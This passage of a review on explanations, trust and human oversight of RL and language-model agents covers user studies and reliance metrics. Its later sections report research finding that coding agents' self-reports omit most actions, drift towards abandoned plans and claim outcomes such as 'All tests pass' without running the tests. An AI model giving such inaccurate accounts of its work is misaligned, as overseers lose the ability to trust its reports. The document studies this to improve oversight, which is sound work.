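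Wu and colleagues tested LangXRL with seven RL developers and seven users of the developers' agents, who worked with simulated cars and with units in the game StarCraft II. The researchers compared it with the earlier network that learned to imitate human explanations, whose sentences they showed as plain text without an interactive display. The users rated their agreement that they knew in which situations the agent would work and how to collaborate with it. The median was 6 out of 7 with LangXRL and 5 with the earlier network.

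This study cannot show that explanations raise trust, because nobody rated an agent without them, and seven people are too few for a one-point difference to mean much. But its question is better than asking about trust in general, because a general trust score would fall when someone discovers a flaw in the agent. One participant reported learning that the car always ignored a bicycle coming from the right, and planned to be very careful with it.

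The team also planted errors by overriding the agent's decision at ten moments in each task. In the driving task, the developers found 61 of 70 planted errors (87%) with LangXRL and 66% with the older method. When participants drove one of the cars themselves, they reached their destination in 90% of attempts after using LangXRL and 68% after using the older method. These results are more informative than the ratings, but each person used both systems and the paper does not mention varying the order, so practice could explain part of the gain.

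### Agents with and without a safety patch

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, showed people both a safe and an unsafe version of an agent, the comparison that calibration requires. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, while an attacking program sometimes forced it to take bad actions. The safe version had a patch meant to keep the agent out of danger. Two of the three patches used a separate safety policy, and the third, SQRL, came from training for reward and safety together.

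An xSRL explanation is a diagram that groups similar states, labels them in English and links them by the agent's actions. For each group, it also shows estimates of the agent's expected reward and its risk of breaking a safety rule. If the agent has a separate safety policy, the diagram marks whether an action came from that policy or from the one pursuing the goal.

The team ran three experiments with 270 people in total. One tested the estimates alone, one tested a diagram without the estimates, and one tested the full xSRL explanation. Each experiment used all three patches, which made nine groups of 30. Although the paper uses the word "trust", it has no trust questionnaire. Shefin and colleagues define trust as whether people can understand the explanations, and they also asked which of two agents was safer. The table gives the share who chose correctly, where guessing would score 50%:

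| Patch | Estimates alone | Diagram alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL (separate safety policy) | 40% | 83% | 70% |
| RRL-MF (separate safety policy) | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| SQRL (trained together) | 77% | 80% | 83% |

Most participants identified the safer agent, which matters more than a high trust score. But the explanations may not be the reason, because every participant had also watched videos in which the unpatched agent failed under attack and a patched agent succeeded. The study had no group that saw only the videos, so it cannot show what the explanations added. Combining the estimates with the diagram also did no better on average than the diagram alone (81% against 84%).

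Participants also predicted what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal. With the full explanation, they got 77% right for safe agents and 60% for unsafe ones. They therefore understood the agent less well when it was unsafe, which is when an operator most needs to step in.

The diagrams were not very faithful either. They predicted the attacked agent's actions 43% of the time and the patched agents' actions only 32% to 34% of the time, though the actions were continuous movements, which are hard to match exactly. Still, people gave better answers about the agents that the diagrams predicted less accurately, which suggests that part of their success came from something other than the diagrams' accuracy.

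### High ratings without a comparison

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) reports some of the highest trust ratings for an RL agent. Its system explains an agent that plays MicroRTS, a small strategy game. The system counts each side's units of every type and estimates how a change in one count affects another when the rest stay the same. It draws an arrow between two types when nearly all the estimates agree on the direction. For example, an arrow might show that more of the agent's long-range units lead to fewer heavy enemy units.

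Eight experienced players of strategy games rated three statements out of 5. The averages were 4.38 for confidence that the agent would act as explained, 4.00 for being able to anticipate its moves, and 4.75 for the explanations being consistent with its strategies. Nobody rated the agent without the diagrams or rated a worse agent, so the scores can't show whether the diagrams raised trust or whether that trust was calibrated. With eight people, a one-point change in one person's answer moves an average by 0.125.

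The statements are also mostly about the explanations, and the experimenter cleared up confusion, as when one player could not make sense of two arrows that seemed to contradict each other. The team presents the ratings as exploratory. A prediction task did include a comparison, and people gave eight correct answers out of eight with the diagrams and four out of eight without. This is promising but rests on 16 answers.

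A similar weakness affects an older study of a robot that plans its route rather than learning by RL. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, had 27 people play the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. The commander's map was out of date because rubble had closed some paths and opened others. The robot proposed a route on each of 12 maps, and the commander judged whether it was the best one. Commanders gained 50 points for a correct judgment, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation.

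The explanations were corrections to the commander's map. The shortest complete explanation contained only the corrections needed to make the robot's route the best one on the updated map. If the commander expected the engineer to take the north corridor, one correction ("rubble blocks the north corridor") might be enough, even if the robot knew of ten other changes. People usually reached the right judgment after an explanation.

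At the end of the study, most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. Chakraborti and colleagues asked this only once, so participants had to judge the change from memory. Asking after each map would have measured how trust changed over repeated explanations.

There was also no group without explanations, and the robot never proposed a route it could not complete, although the instructions warned that it might. The twelve workable routes might have raised trust by themselves.

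### When a study includes no explanation

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) included a group without explanations. Unlike an RL agent, a BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent follows goals and plans that a programmer has written. This makes its explanations easier to trust, because a program can read the reasons from the plans.

In one of his examples, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation lists six factors, including that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee and that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. A contrastive explanation of why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's needs only two factors, that it has a card and that it prefers to use its own.

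Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Each person saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. The table shows median trust out of 5. The paper gives two different figures for full explanations in different passages, so both appear here:

| System | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.50 | 3.00 or 3.17 | 3.33 |
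| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 or 3.00 | 3.50 |

People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but trust with either kind did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation. Without the no-explanation condition, the results would have suggested that contrastive explanations build trust, when they may only have avoided the loss of trust caused by full ones.

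Winikoff goes further and concludes that full explanations reduced trust. The evidence for this is weaker, since the difference in trust was not significant. In two of the six scenarios, though, people who read full explanations were significantly less likely than those who read none to believe that the system had done the right thing. He suggests that the explanations were too long or complex. A full list of reasons may also give readers more to disagree with.

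Both systems behaved properly, so the study cannot show whether contrastive explanations would also have raised trust in a system that was making a mistake.

His data also give an idea of how noisy trust ratings are. He measured trust in each system with both a single question and a longer set of questions, and excluded anyone whose two scores differed by at least 2 points on a 10-point scale. This removed 27 of the 131 people who had passed the attention checks. Among the rest, general trust in technology correlated at 0.52 with trust in the pancake robot and 0.38 with trust in the drone. Part of any trust score therefore reflects what the person thought before the study, so in a small study a few technology enthusiasts in one group could produce a difference between groups.

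### Explanations with nothing in them

Comparing an explanation with none still leaves open whether its content mattered, because people may respond to being given any reason at all. Drug trials deal with the same problem by giving one group a placebo. For the engineer robot, a placebo explanation might be:

> The engineer went east because its policy selected the action of moving east.

An explanation can have the form of a reason but tell the operator nothing new. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) tested such explanations with a program that recommends food. Thirty people received real explanations, empty ones or none, and the empty ones produced levels of trust similar to the real ones. The groups were too small to show that the two are equally effective, but the result is a good reason not to attribute a rise in trust to an explanation's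 content.

Poor explanations can also lower people's ratings of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy* (2019), Nourani and colleagues showed people an image classifier with explanations that either matched human reasoning or did not. People who saw explanations that did not match significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy.

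Neither study involved RL, but their results suggest a problem for it. If an agent responds to something that makes no sense to a person, a faithful explanation will look meaningless and could lead people to trust a competent agent less than they should, while an invented reason could lead them to trust an incompetent one. None of the studies of agents above included a placebo group.

### The case for objective measures

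In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers rely too heavily on what people say about explanations. Ratings depend on who takes part and how the questions are worded, and a good rating does not show that the explanation served its purpose. They propose measuring "actionability", an explanation's ability to change what people do.

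For people who are checking an agent, one suggestion is to ask them to identify its next action, its overall goal or its next intermediate goal, or which change to the situation would make it act differently. For people who work beside an agent, the suggested measures are the team's score and how often the partners get in each other's way. Another recommendation is to include a group without explanations in every study. That group might receive a plain description of the agent's next action, much like a placebo.

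Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge that these measures have weaknesses. People can often guess the next action, a team can do well without any explanation, and the time people take to answer is a noisy measure of how hard an explanation is to use. To test whether people can predict an agent's goal, researchers must train several agents with different rewards, which takes more resources. This would be worthwhile for research on trust, because some of those agents could be bad ones. One of the goals Gyevnar and Towers suggest for a simulated soldier is to die as soon as possible, and explanations that raised trust in that soldier would have failed.

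Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings but also want researchers to check whether people's beliefs match their performance, since someone who is confident and wrong may be worse off than someone who received no explanation. A trust study of the engineer could do this with a reliable robot and a faulty one, each with real explanations, empty ones or none. Each person would rate their trust and then predict whether the robot was about to make a mistake. With 30 people in each of the six groups, the study would need 180 participants, fewer than Shefin and colleagues recruited.

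## Do explanations help people follow the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong?

An operator can give the engineer robot a high trust rating and then follow it past a victim it should have stopped for. To find out whether explanations improve her decisions, researchers have to observe what she does when she and the robot disagree, and know which of them was right.

### Switching and holding firm

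In a common type of experiment, a person decides alone, then sees the agent's choice and decides again. Two shares describe how well she relies on the agent:

switching = times she changed to the agent's choice / times she was wrong and the agent was right

holding firm = times she kept her own choice / times she was right and the agent was wrong

Cases in which the two agree from the start drop out, because she would have made the same choice without the agent. Suppose an operator disagrees with the engineer 60 times. The robot is right in 40 of these cases and she is right in the other 20. These numbers are invented:

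| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot right, she switches | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Robot wrong, she holds firm | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Correct decisions | 38 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Times she follows the robot's mistake | 12 | 15 |

With explanations she makes three more correct decisions overall. She overrules the robot six fewer times when it is right, but follows it three more times when it is wrong. The explanations therefore leave her worse off if following a wrong robot does more than twice as much harm as overruling a right one. If overruling a right robot wastes three minutes on an empty pile and following a wrong one delays the medic by ten, she loses 150 minutes without explanations (10 × 3 + 12 × 10) and 162 with them (4 × 3 + 15 × 10).

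Whether explanations help also depends on how often the agent is right. If the robot had been right in only 20 of the 60 disagreements, the same percentages would give 31 correct decisions without explanations and 28 with them. So an explanation that helps people work with a good agent can make them worse at working with a poor one, even if it affects their behaviour in the same way.

### A robot that explained its safety advice

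In an experiment similar to the rescue task, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, had people search a simulated town with a robot scout. At each building, the robot announced whether it thought the place was safe, and the person decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off, but anyone who entered a dangerous building without it was fatally injured, and the team had to start again. One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it occasionally called a dangerous building safe. The paper gives this version's error rate as 16.7%.

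The robot planned with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) and had not learned by RL. In a POMDP, the robot assigns probabilities to whatever it cannot see and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its decisions are easier to explain than a neural network's because a template can copy the probabilities into a sentence. Some participants heard only the robot's assessment. Others also heard its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had picked up.

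Participants did not commit to a decision before they heard from the robot, so nobody can calculate switching and holding firm from the results. But the published averages allow a rough estimate of how often people followed right advice and overruled wrong advice. Each decision either followed the robot or went against it, so

share of decisions that followed right advice = (share that followed the robot + share that were correct − 16.7%) / 2

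With the verdict alone, people followed the faulty robot in 74.2% of decisions and were correct in 71.9%, which gives 64.7%. The robot was right 83.3% of the time, so people followed about 78% of its right advice. The last two columns of the table are estimates of this kind, and they assume that the error rate was the same in every group:

| What the faulty robot gave | Correct decisions | Successful missions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overruled |
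|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 71.9% | 52.2% | 78% | 43% |
| Verdict and confidence | 91.9% | 97.1% | 96% | 72% |
| Verdict and sensor readings | 87.0% | 93.7% | 91% | 66% |

People apparently got better both at following the robot when it was right and at overruling it when it was wrong, a much better result than in the invented example. The share of decisions that followed the robot did not change significantly, so measuring only that share would have missed the improvement.

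The explanations probably worked because they were different when the robot was wrong. If the camera missed a gunman but the microphone picked up an unfriendly conversation, the conflict lowered the robot's confidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that a person could learn a rule of thumb, such as ignoring the robot when its confidence is below 75%. With the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference. People who heard its confidence made the fewest correct decisions (87.8%, against 93.4% with the verdict alone). A modest confidence figure may have made them doubt good advice, though the gap could also be due to chance.

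Adding the robot's confidence to its verdict greatly improved people's decisions with the faulty robot, but on the trust questionnaire they then rated its ability about as highly as the perfect robot's. With the verdict alone, they rated the faulty robot 4.31 out of 7 and the perfect one 6.39. With confidence added, the ratings were 6.15 and 6.18. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because the explanations made it more useful. People who were given its confidence but no other explanation also felt that they understood how it made decisions, although the percentage gave them no information about the broken camera.

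*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), a companion paper on the same experiment, describes an explanation that failed. It reported only what the chemical sensor and the camera found, along with advice about the gear. When the camera reported no gunmen, people had no second source to compare it with. People working with the faulty robot made correct decisions 74.0% of the time with this explanation, about the same as with the verdict alone, and trusted the robot no more. So a longer explanation that describes the process accurately can be useless if people can't act on it.

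The companion paper also shows two weaknesses in the evidence. The team recruited the verdict-only group in a first round and the confidence and three-sensor groups in a second, so assignment between the first group and the other two was not random. The team also discarded incomplete answers from 18 people, all of whom had received explanations, so the people who remained in the explanation groups may have been the more patient ones. A gain of 15 to 20 percentage points is probably too large for either weakness to explain, but the exact figures remain uncertain.

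### Taking control from an RL agent

In the town search, the robot gave advice and the person made the decision. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, consider an RL agent that acts by itself while an operator watches. At any step she can end its control, at a cost of c. She then acts in its place for h steps before the agent resumes. This means that she should take over when

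(reward from her h steps + value of letting the agent resume) − c > value of leaving the agent in control

Suppose a robot will earn 5 points if its user leaves it alone, and 8 if she steers it for three steps and then hands back control. If the penalty for taking over is 2 points, she should step in, because she would net 6 points instead of 5. If the penalty is 4 points, she would net only 4, so she should let the robot carry on, even though she is right that it is making a mistake. A standard that requires her to hold firm whenever she is right would wrongly count this choice as overreliance.

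Menkes and colleagues doubt that it is feasible to explain each state in real time and expect the operator to decide immediately. They therefore show the operator a policy summary beforehand, made of clips of the agent's past behaviour. A search algorithm picks the clips that best train a simple model to predict the agent's actions in other situations, on the theory that these clips should also teach a person well.

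Most of the paper is a proposal, but it also reports a first experiment on takeover decisions. The team built a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a four-lane highway but badly in the leftmost, where it could only accelerate or only brake. Participants watched five clips, chosen to score either high or low on the team's measure. They then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and picked the scene in each pair where they would rather take control. Five of the pairs had a right answer. People who had seen the high-scoring clips did better (160 participants, p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise the left lane as the problem.

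This shows that the choice of examples affects whether people can tell where an agent is weak, but not that a summary is better than none, because everybody saw one. Participants never took control of a moving car or faced a penalty for taking over. Since they had to pick one scene from each pair, the test could not detect people who would intervene too often. The explanations were clips, so the result is weak evidence about sentences. In a pilot study, a summary that included a collision led people to expect collisions from the agent, regardless of what it showed about speed and lane changes. A sentence about a rare crash might well have the same effect.

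### Larger studies of AI advisers

Much more evidence comes from AI advisers, programs that answer one question and wait for a person to accept or reject the answer. Menkes and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations did not always help people make better use of an AI's recommendations.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured both whether people switched to a program's advice and whether they kept their own decisions. In the study, 306 people each judged ten loan applications. They made a decision, saw the advice of a program that was right on seven of the ten, and then decided again. One group got no explanations. The others could explore explanations through a dashboard, a chat with fixed questions, a chat that also referred to the person's own reasons, or a free conversation with an assistant based on GPT-4.

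| Type of explanation | Switching | Holding firm | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chat with fixed questions | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chat that used the person's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four kinds of explanation significantly reduced holding firm, while only the chat with fixed questions significantly increased switching. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The invented example has the same pattern, but here the benefit was smaller and the harm larger. The program was wrong only three times per person, so each person's figure for holding firm rests on at most three cases, but the averages cover about 61 people per group.

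People who conversed freely with the GPT-4 assistant overrelied on the program the most, although they also spent the most time on the study, an average of 62 minutes compared with 22 for people without explanations. They were also the worst of the four explanation groups at naming the factors that most influenced the program. He and colleagues suspect that the conversation gave people an illusion of understanding. A newer model might explain more accurately, but if it were more fluent, it could also strengthen that illusion.

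Trust did not help people choose between following the program and overruling it. People who rated their trust higher tended to switch to the program's answer more often when it was right, but to keep their own answer less often when it was wrong. These correlations were weak, at most about 0.2 in either direction. The two tendencies roughly cancelled out, so trust was not significantly related to accuracy when the person and the program had initially disagreed. People who could correctly name the program's most important factors made more accurate decisions (a correlation of 0.33), though they too kept their own answer less often.

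However, anyone who accepted all the advice would have scored 70%, more than the average of any group, with a holding-firm rate of zero. Overreliance was therefore not the only reason for poor results, since many people also rejected good advice. The program made so few mistakes on these ten applications that overruling it would raise a person's score only if they were quite accurate about when to do so.

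Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how explanations and sources affect people's reliance on a model's answers. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with answers from an invented language model called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave supporting facts and were not meant to describe how the model had reached its answer.

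| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations led people to agree more often with both right and wrong answers. People's overall accuracy rose slightly, as in the invented example, because the gain on right answers was larger. Sources were more useful because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When Theta's answers were shown alone, people agreed with the wrong ones more than the right ones because the team had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Participants did not answer before seeing the advice, so the agreement figures include some people who would have given the same answer anyway.

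Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had this flaw, so the particular questions may account for some of the difference. Still, Kim and colleagues have a good case that visible flaws help people avoid accepting wrong answers. Developers who use a language model to make explanations read smoothly may hide those flaws.

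### When the agent keeps moving

A robot keeps acting while its operator reads an explanation, unlike a loan application, which doesn't change while someone reads about it. If the robot takes a step every two seconds and the operator needs ten seconds to read the explanation and decide, it will be five steps down the wrong corridor before she stops it, and will need five more to come back. Nayyar (2020) makes a similar point about robots that guide people out of buildings in an emergency. Explanations have raised trust in robots when time was not critical, but they could slow people down in an evacuation, and human emergency staff are trained to avoid conversation for that reason.

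In the adviser studies, people had to submit an answer, so they made a choice each time. When an operator supervises a running agent, its action goes ahead unless she intervenes. If she hesitates because she can't decide whether an explanation makes sense, the effect is the same as following the agent.

However, she gets more than one chance to catch a mistake. Suppose the robot is heading the wrong way and she has a 40% chance of stopping it at each step. The chance that it is still going after four steps is 0.6⁴, or 13%. If explanations reduce her chance of stopping it to 25% per step, that rises to 0.75⁴, or 32%. Both figures assume that she judges each step afresh. A person who accepted the robot's reason at the first step will probably accept it at the second, so the true figures are likely to be higher. If the robot is moving away from a victim, the harm also grows with every step.

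The finding that plausible explanations make people accept more wrong choices will probably carry over to running agents, because operators under time pressure have less opportunity to check what they read. The accuracy scores will not carry over, because one missed error can spoil everything that follows and taking over has its own drawbacks. The benefit of sources is also doubtful for running agents, because checking them takes time. People who opened at least one link spent about twice as long on a question as those who were offered links but opened none.

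None of these experiments had people supervise a moving RL agent, with and without natural-language explanations, and counted their good and bad takeovers. Even the robot scout waited at each building until its partner had decided. Gyevnar and Towers distinguish oversight, in which people observe or instruct agents, from support, in which an agent assists a person with a task. The adviser studies are about support, but operators need evidence about oversight. A researcher could get it by recording each time an operator took over or chose not to, then simulating what would have happened with the other choice.

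### Ways to reduce overreliance

The best evidence for showing uncertainty comes from a task with a robot, where the faulty scout's confidence helped because it tended to fall when the scout was wrong. An RL agent may not have a number that does this. If its policy gives "east" a probability of 99%, the agent will almost certainly go east, but it may be just as likely to do so in a building where going east is a mistake. Kim and colleagues note that in recent studies of language models, some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people rely on the models appropriately and others did not. Before showing operators a confidence figure, developers should test whether it is lower when the agent is wrong, including in situations unlike those it was trained in.

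Explanations can also make the agent easier to check. The scout's three sensor readings did, since a person could compare the camera with the microphone at a glance. Links helped less. Among Kim and colleagues' participants, 189 of 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who were offered links but ignored them. (More careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not account for the whole difference.) The evidence should be on the screen the operator is already watching. If the explanation is that the room to the east is unexplored, the program could highlight that room on her map. If the medic has just radioed from there, she will know that the robot is working from outdated information. Such a check can't expose a false reason built from true facts, but she doesn't need to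 know the robot's real reason to see that the trip is pointless.

People might also rely on an agent more carefully if they have to think before they see its answer. He and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which "cognitive forcing", meaning design features that make people engage with a problem instead of accepting the advice, reduced overreliance. In the loan study, everyone decided first, and people with explanations still gave up most of their correct answers when the program disagreed. Deciding first was clearly not enough, though the study can't show whether it helped, because no group skipped this step. Reminding people of their own reasons during the chat made no significant difference.

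An operator can't write down her own choice before every step a moving robot takes, but she could do so in training, with paused scenes like those Menkes and colleagues used. She would say whether she would take over, read the explanation, and then watch what happened. That would also teach her how often the explanations were a good guide, which participants in the loan study had little chance to learn.

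Another option is to explain less often. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2023) argue that constant explanations are unnecessary and can overload people, and propose a robot that estimates how much its partner trusts it and times its explanations accordingly. But a robot that explains itself whenever trust is low may talk its partner out of a justified doubt. Timing explanations by how likely the robot is to be wrong would be safer, though that again requires a reliable measure of its uncertainty.

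## What changes when the agent writes its own account?

The explanations so far have come from a program separate from the agent, whether a template, a network trained on players' remarks, or a language model reading the log. But a language model can also be the agent. A coding agent, for example, reads files, edits them and runs commands while the developer does something else. It also states a plan, comments on its progress and ends with a self-report, an account of its own work. Developers now use RL in training such agents. The same network produces both the commands and the sentences about them.

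An agent should be able to describe its work accurately, since the record of what it did is often still in its prompt. But a reward for finishing the task does not reward an accurate report. Suppose training gives 1 point whenever a hidden set of tests passes, and two runs produce identical code. One run ends with "I fixed the bug but did not try it on older versions" and the other with "Everything works." Both receive 1 point, so the reward does not favor the candid report.

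Rewarding an agent for people's approval could make its reports less candid. If, to use invented figures, reviewers accepted a candid report 70% of the time and a confident one 90%, training would favour the confident one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe the same risk in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Tired reviewers tend to accept fluent accounts, and if developers count approval as success, agents may learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans. The paper presents this as a possible feedback loop and does not measure it.

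Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which this reasoning did not reflect what drove the agent's actions, so it needs the same kind of test as an explanation written by a separate program.

### The plan, the log and the report

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of an agent's work its report covers, using 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 83% of them.

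Each session can leave three records. The plan is what the agent says it will do, in prose or in a task list. The log is the sequence of tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files, edit them or run programs. The report is the agent's last message to the developer. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the software around it records the log, which can therefore be used to check the other two. To compare the records, the team sorted their contents into six types of action, including reading, writing and running commands. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the steps in prose plans and the claims in each report.

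Omission is the share of the log that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to / all logged actions)

The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. If each claim refers to a different action, omission is 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. Across 5,115 sessions, average omission was 0.906, so reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions.

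That figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all twelve handlers" counts as reporting one edit and omitting eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report covering everything would be as long as the log. The average also gives every action the same weight. About 0.3% of the logged actions looked irreversible, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A developer would want to know about those but wouldn't need a list of opened files, and the average doesn't show which kind of action the reports left out.

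For a second measure, recoverability, the team gave the language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent must have taken. A program compared this list with the log:

F1 = 2 × matching actions / (actions listed + actions logged)

Four guesses, all correct, against 59 logged actions give an F1 of 8/63, or 0.13. The average was 0.20, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log. This is generous, because if every action on the list were correct, an F1 of 0.20 would mean that the model had recovered only 11% of the log. The model also had to match only the number of actions of each type, not the files or the order.

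Omission from the reports was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The abstract describes this as no dependence, though the difference was statistically significant. A developer could not use a thin report as a sign that the code needed fixing, because nearly all the reports were thin.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

Agents often depart from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure this by finding the longest series of steps that appear in the same order in the plan and the log, ignoring anything in between. Divergence is the share of the plan outside that series. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads, edits, reads and edits again, and never runs the tests. Two of the three planned steps happened in order, so divergence is 1/3. Divergence averaged 0.36 across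 the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan.

The team then checked whether the report resembles the plan more than the log. Suppose the report in the example is "I updated the file and the tests pass", which implies an edit followed by a test run. Both steps are in the plan, but only the edit is in the log:

repair index = 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5

A positive index means that the report is closer to the plan than to the actual work. The median across 2,327 sessions was exactly zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. But the index rose as execution departed from the plan (a correlation of 0.55), and adjusting for the lengths of the three records barely changed this. In the sessions that departed furthest, most reports resembled the abandoned plan more than the actual work.

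Part of this pattern follows from the formula. The index can be above zero only when the agent leaves its plan, because if the log contains the whole plan in order, any steps that the report shares with the plan are also in the log. The formula does not force a positive index in the sessions with the most divergence, though, so these are better evidence that reports really drift. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not infer that the agents meant to mislead anyone. A model might use its plan as an outline when it summarises the work.

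### A judge that was too generous

A thin report can still be accurate. To check accuracy, the team first used rules that looked for a file or command named in the claim. A language model then judged the claims that the rules couldn't place. The team tested this judge by coding 99 of its claims by hand, without seeing its verdicts:

| | Judge found support in the log | Judge found no support |
|---|---|---|
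| Support found by hand | 29 | 7 |
| No support found by hand | 37 | 26 |

The judge credited the agent with 67% of these claims, compared with 36% in the human coding. The two sets of verdicts matched on 55 claims (56%), and random verdicts given at the same rates would have matched on about 45%. The judge was evidently unreliable even with access to the log.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore conclude only that the true share of unsupported claims is probably higher than the 35.3% the judge found overall. The 64% of claims found false in the hand coding can't be generalized to all claims, because that sample contained only claims the rules could not place. The omission measure also depends partly on the judge. They argue that a generous judge can only make reports look more complete than they are. This is mostly right, but the judge also rejected seven claims that the human coding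 accepted.

In one published example of an unsupported claim, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no such command. A third claimed to have opened a request to merge its code when it had only inspected existing work. The agents often reported an outcome without taking the action that would have established it. About a third of all claims concerned outcomes, which are the claims developers most need to check and the hardest to match to a line in the log.

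### How people judge a plausible plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), which shares two authors with the loan study, tested whether people trust agents' plans appropriately. In the study, 248 people used a GPT-3.5-turbo agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, approve or correct each step, do both, or only watch.

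Trust in a plan counted as calibrated if a person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted all six would score 50%, which was also the actual average. In the groups that could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% of people trusted each flawed plan.

One flaw shows why. The user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions in a single step. This makes sense in English, but the agent took only one action per step, so it dropped a transaction. The table gives the share of tasks that ended correctly:

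| Task | Agent alone | People approved steps | People edited plans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Checking each step helped with the trip task, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Editing plans helped a few people with the currency exchange task but damaged the correct plan for the alarm task. Neither checking nor editing significantly improved calibration, and people who did both found the work more demanding. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. A current agent would probably avoid many of these errors, but the plans containing its remaining errors would read at least as well.

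### An interface for finding errors

Perhaps people need better tools for checking the agent's account. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to build one for Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people watched the agent work and could read its full record, which many found long and repetitive. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it could not find it, and only three people noticed.

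The second study compared shorter summaries of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, people noticed the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But the comments also suggest that the format mattered, because people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website but not that it copied the wrong price.

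For the third study, the team combined the requirements and assumptions with links to the agent's text and screenshots. Each person judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the old interface for four and the new one for four:

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when rightly accepting an answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
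| Confidence when wrongly accepting an answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

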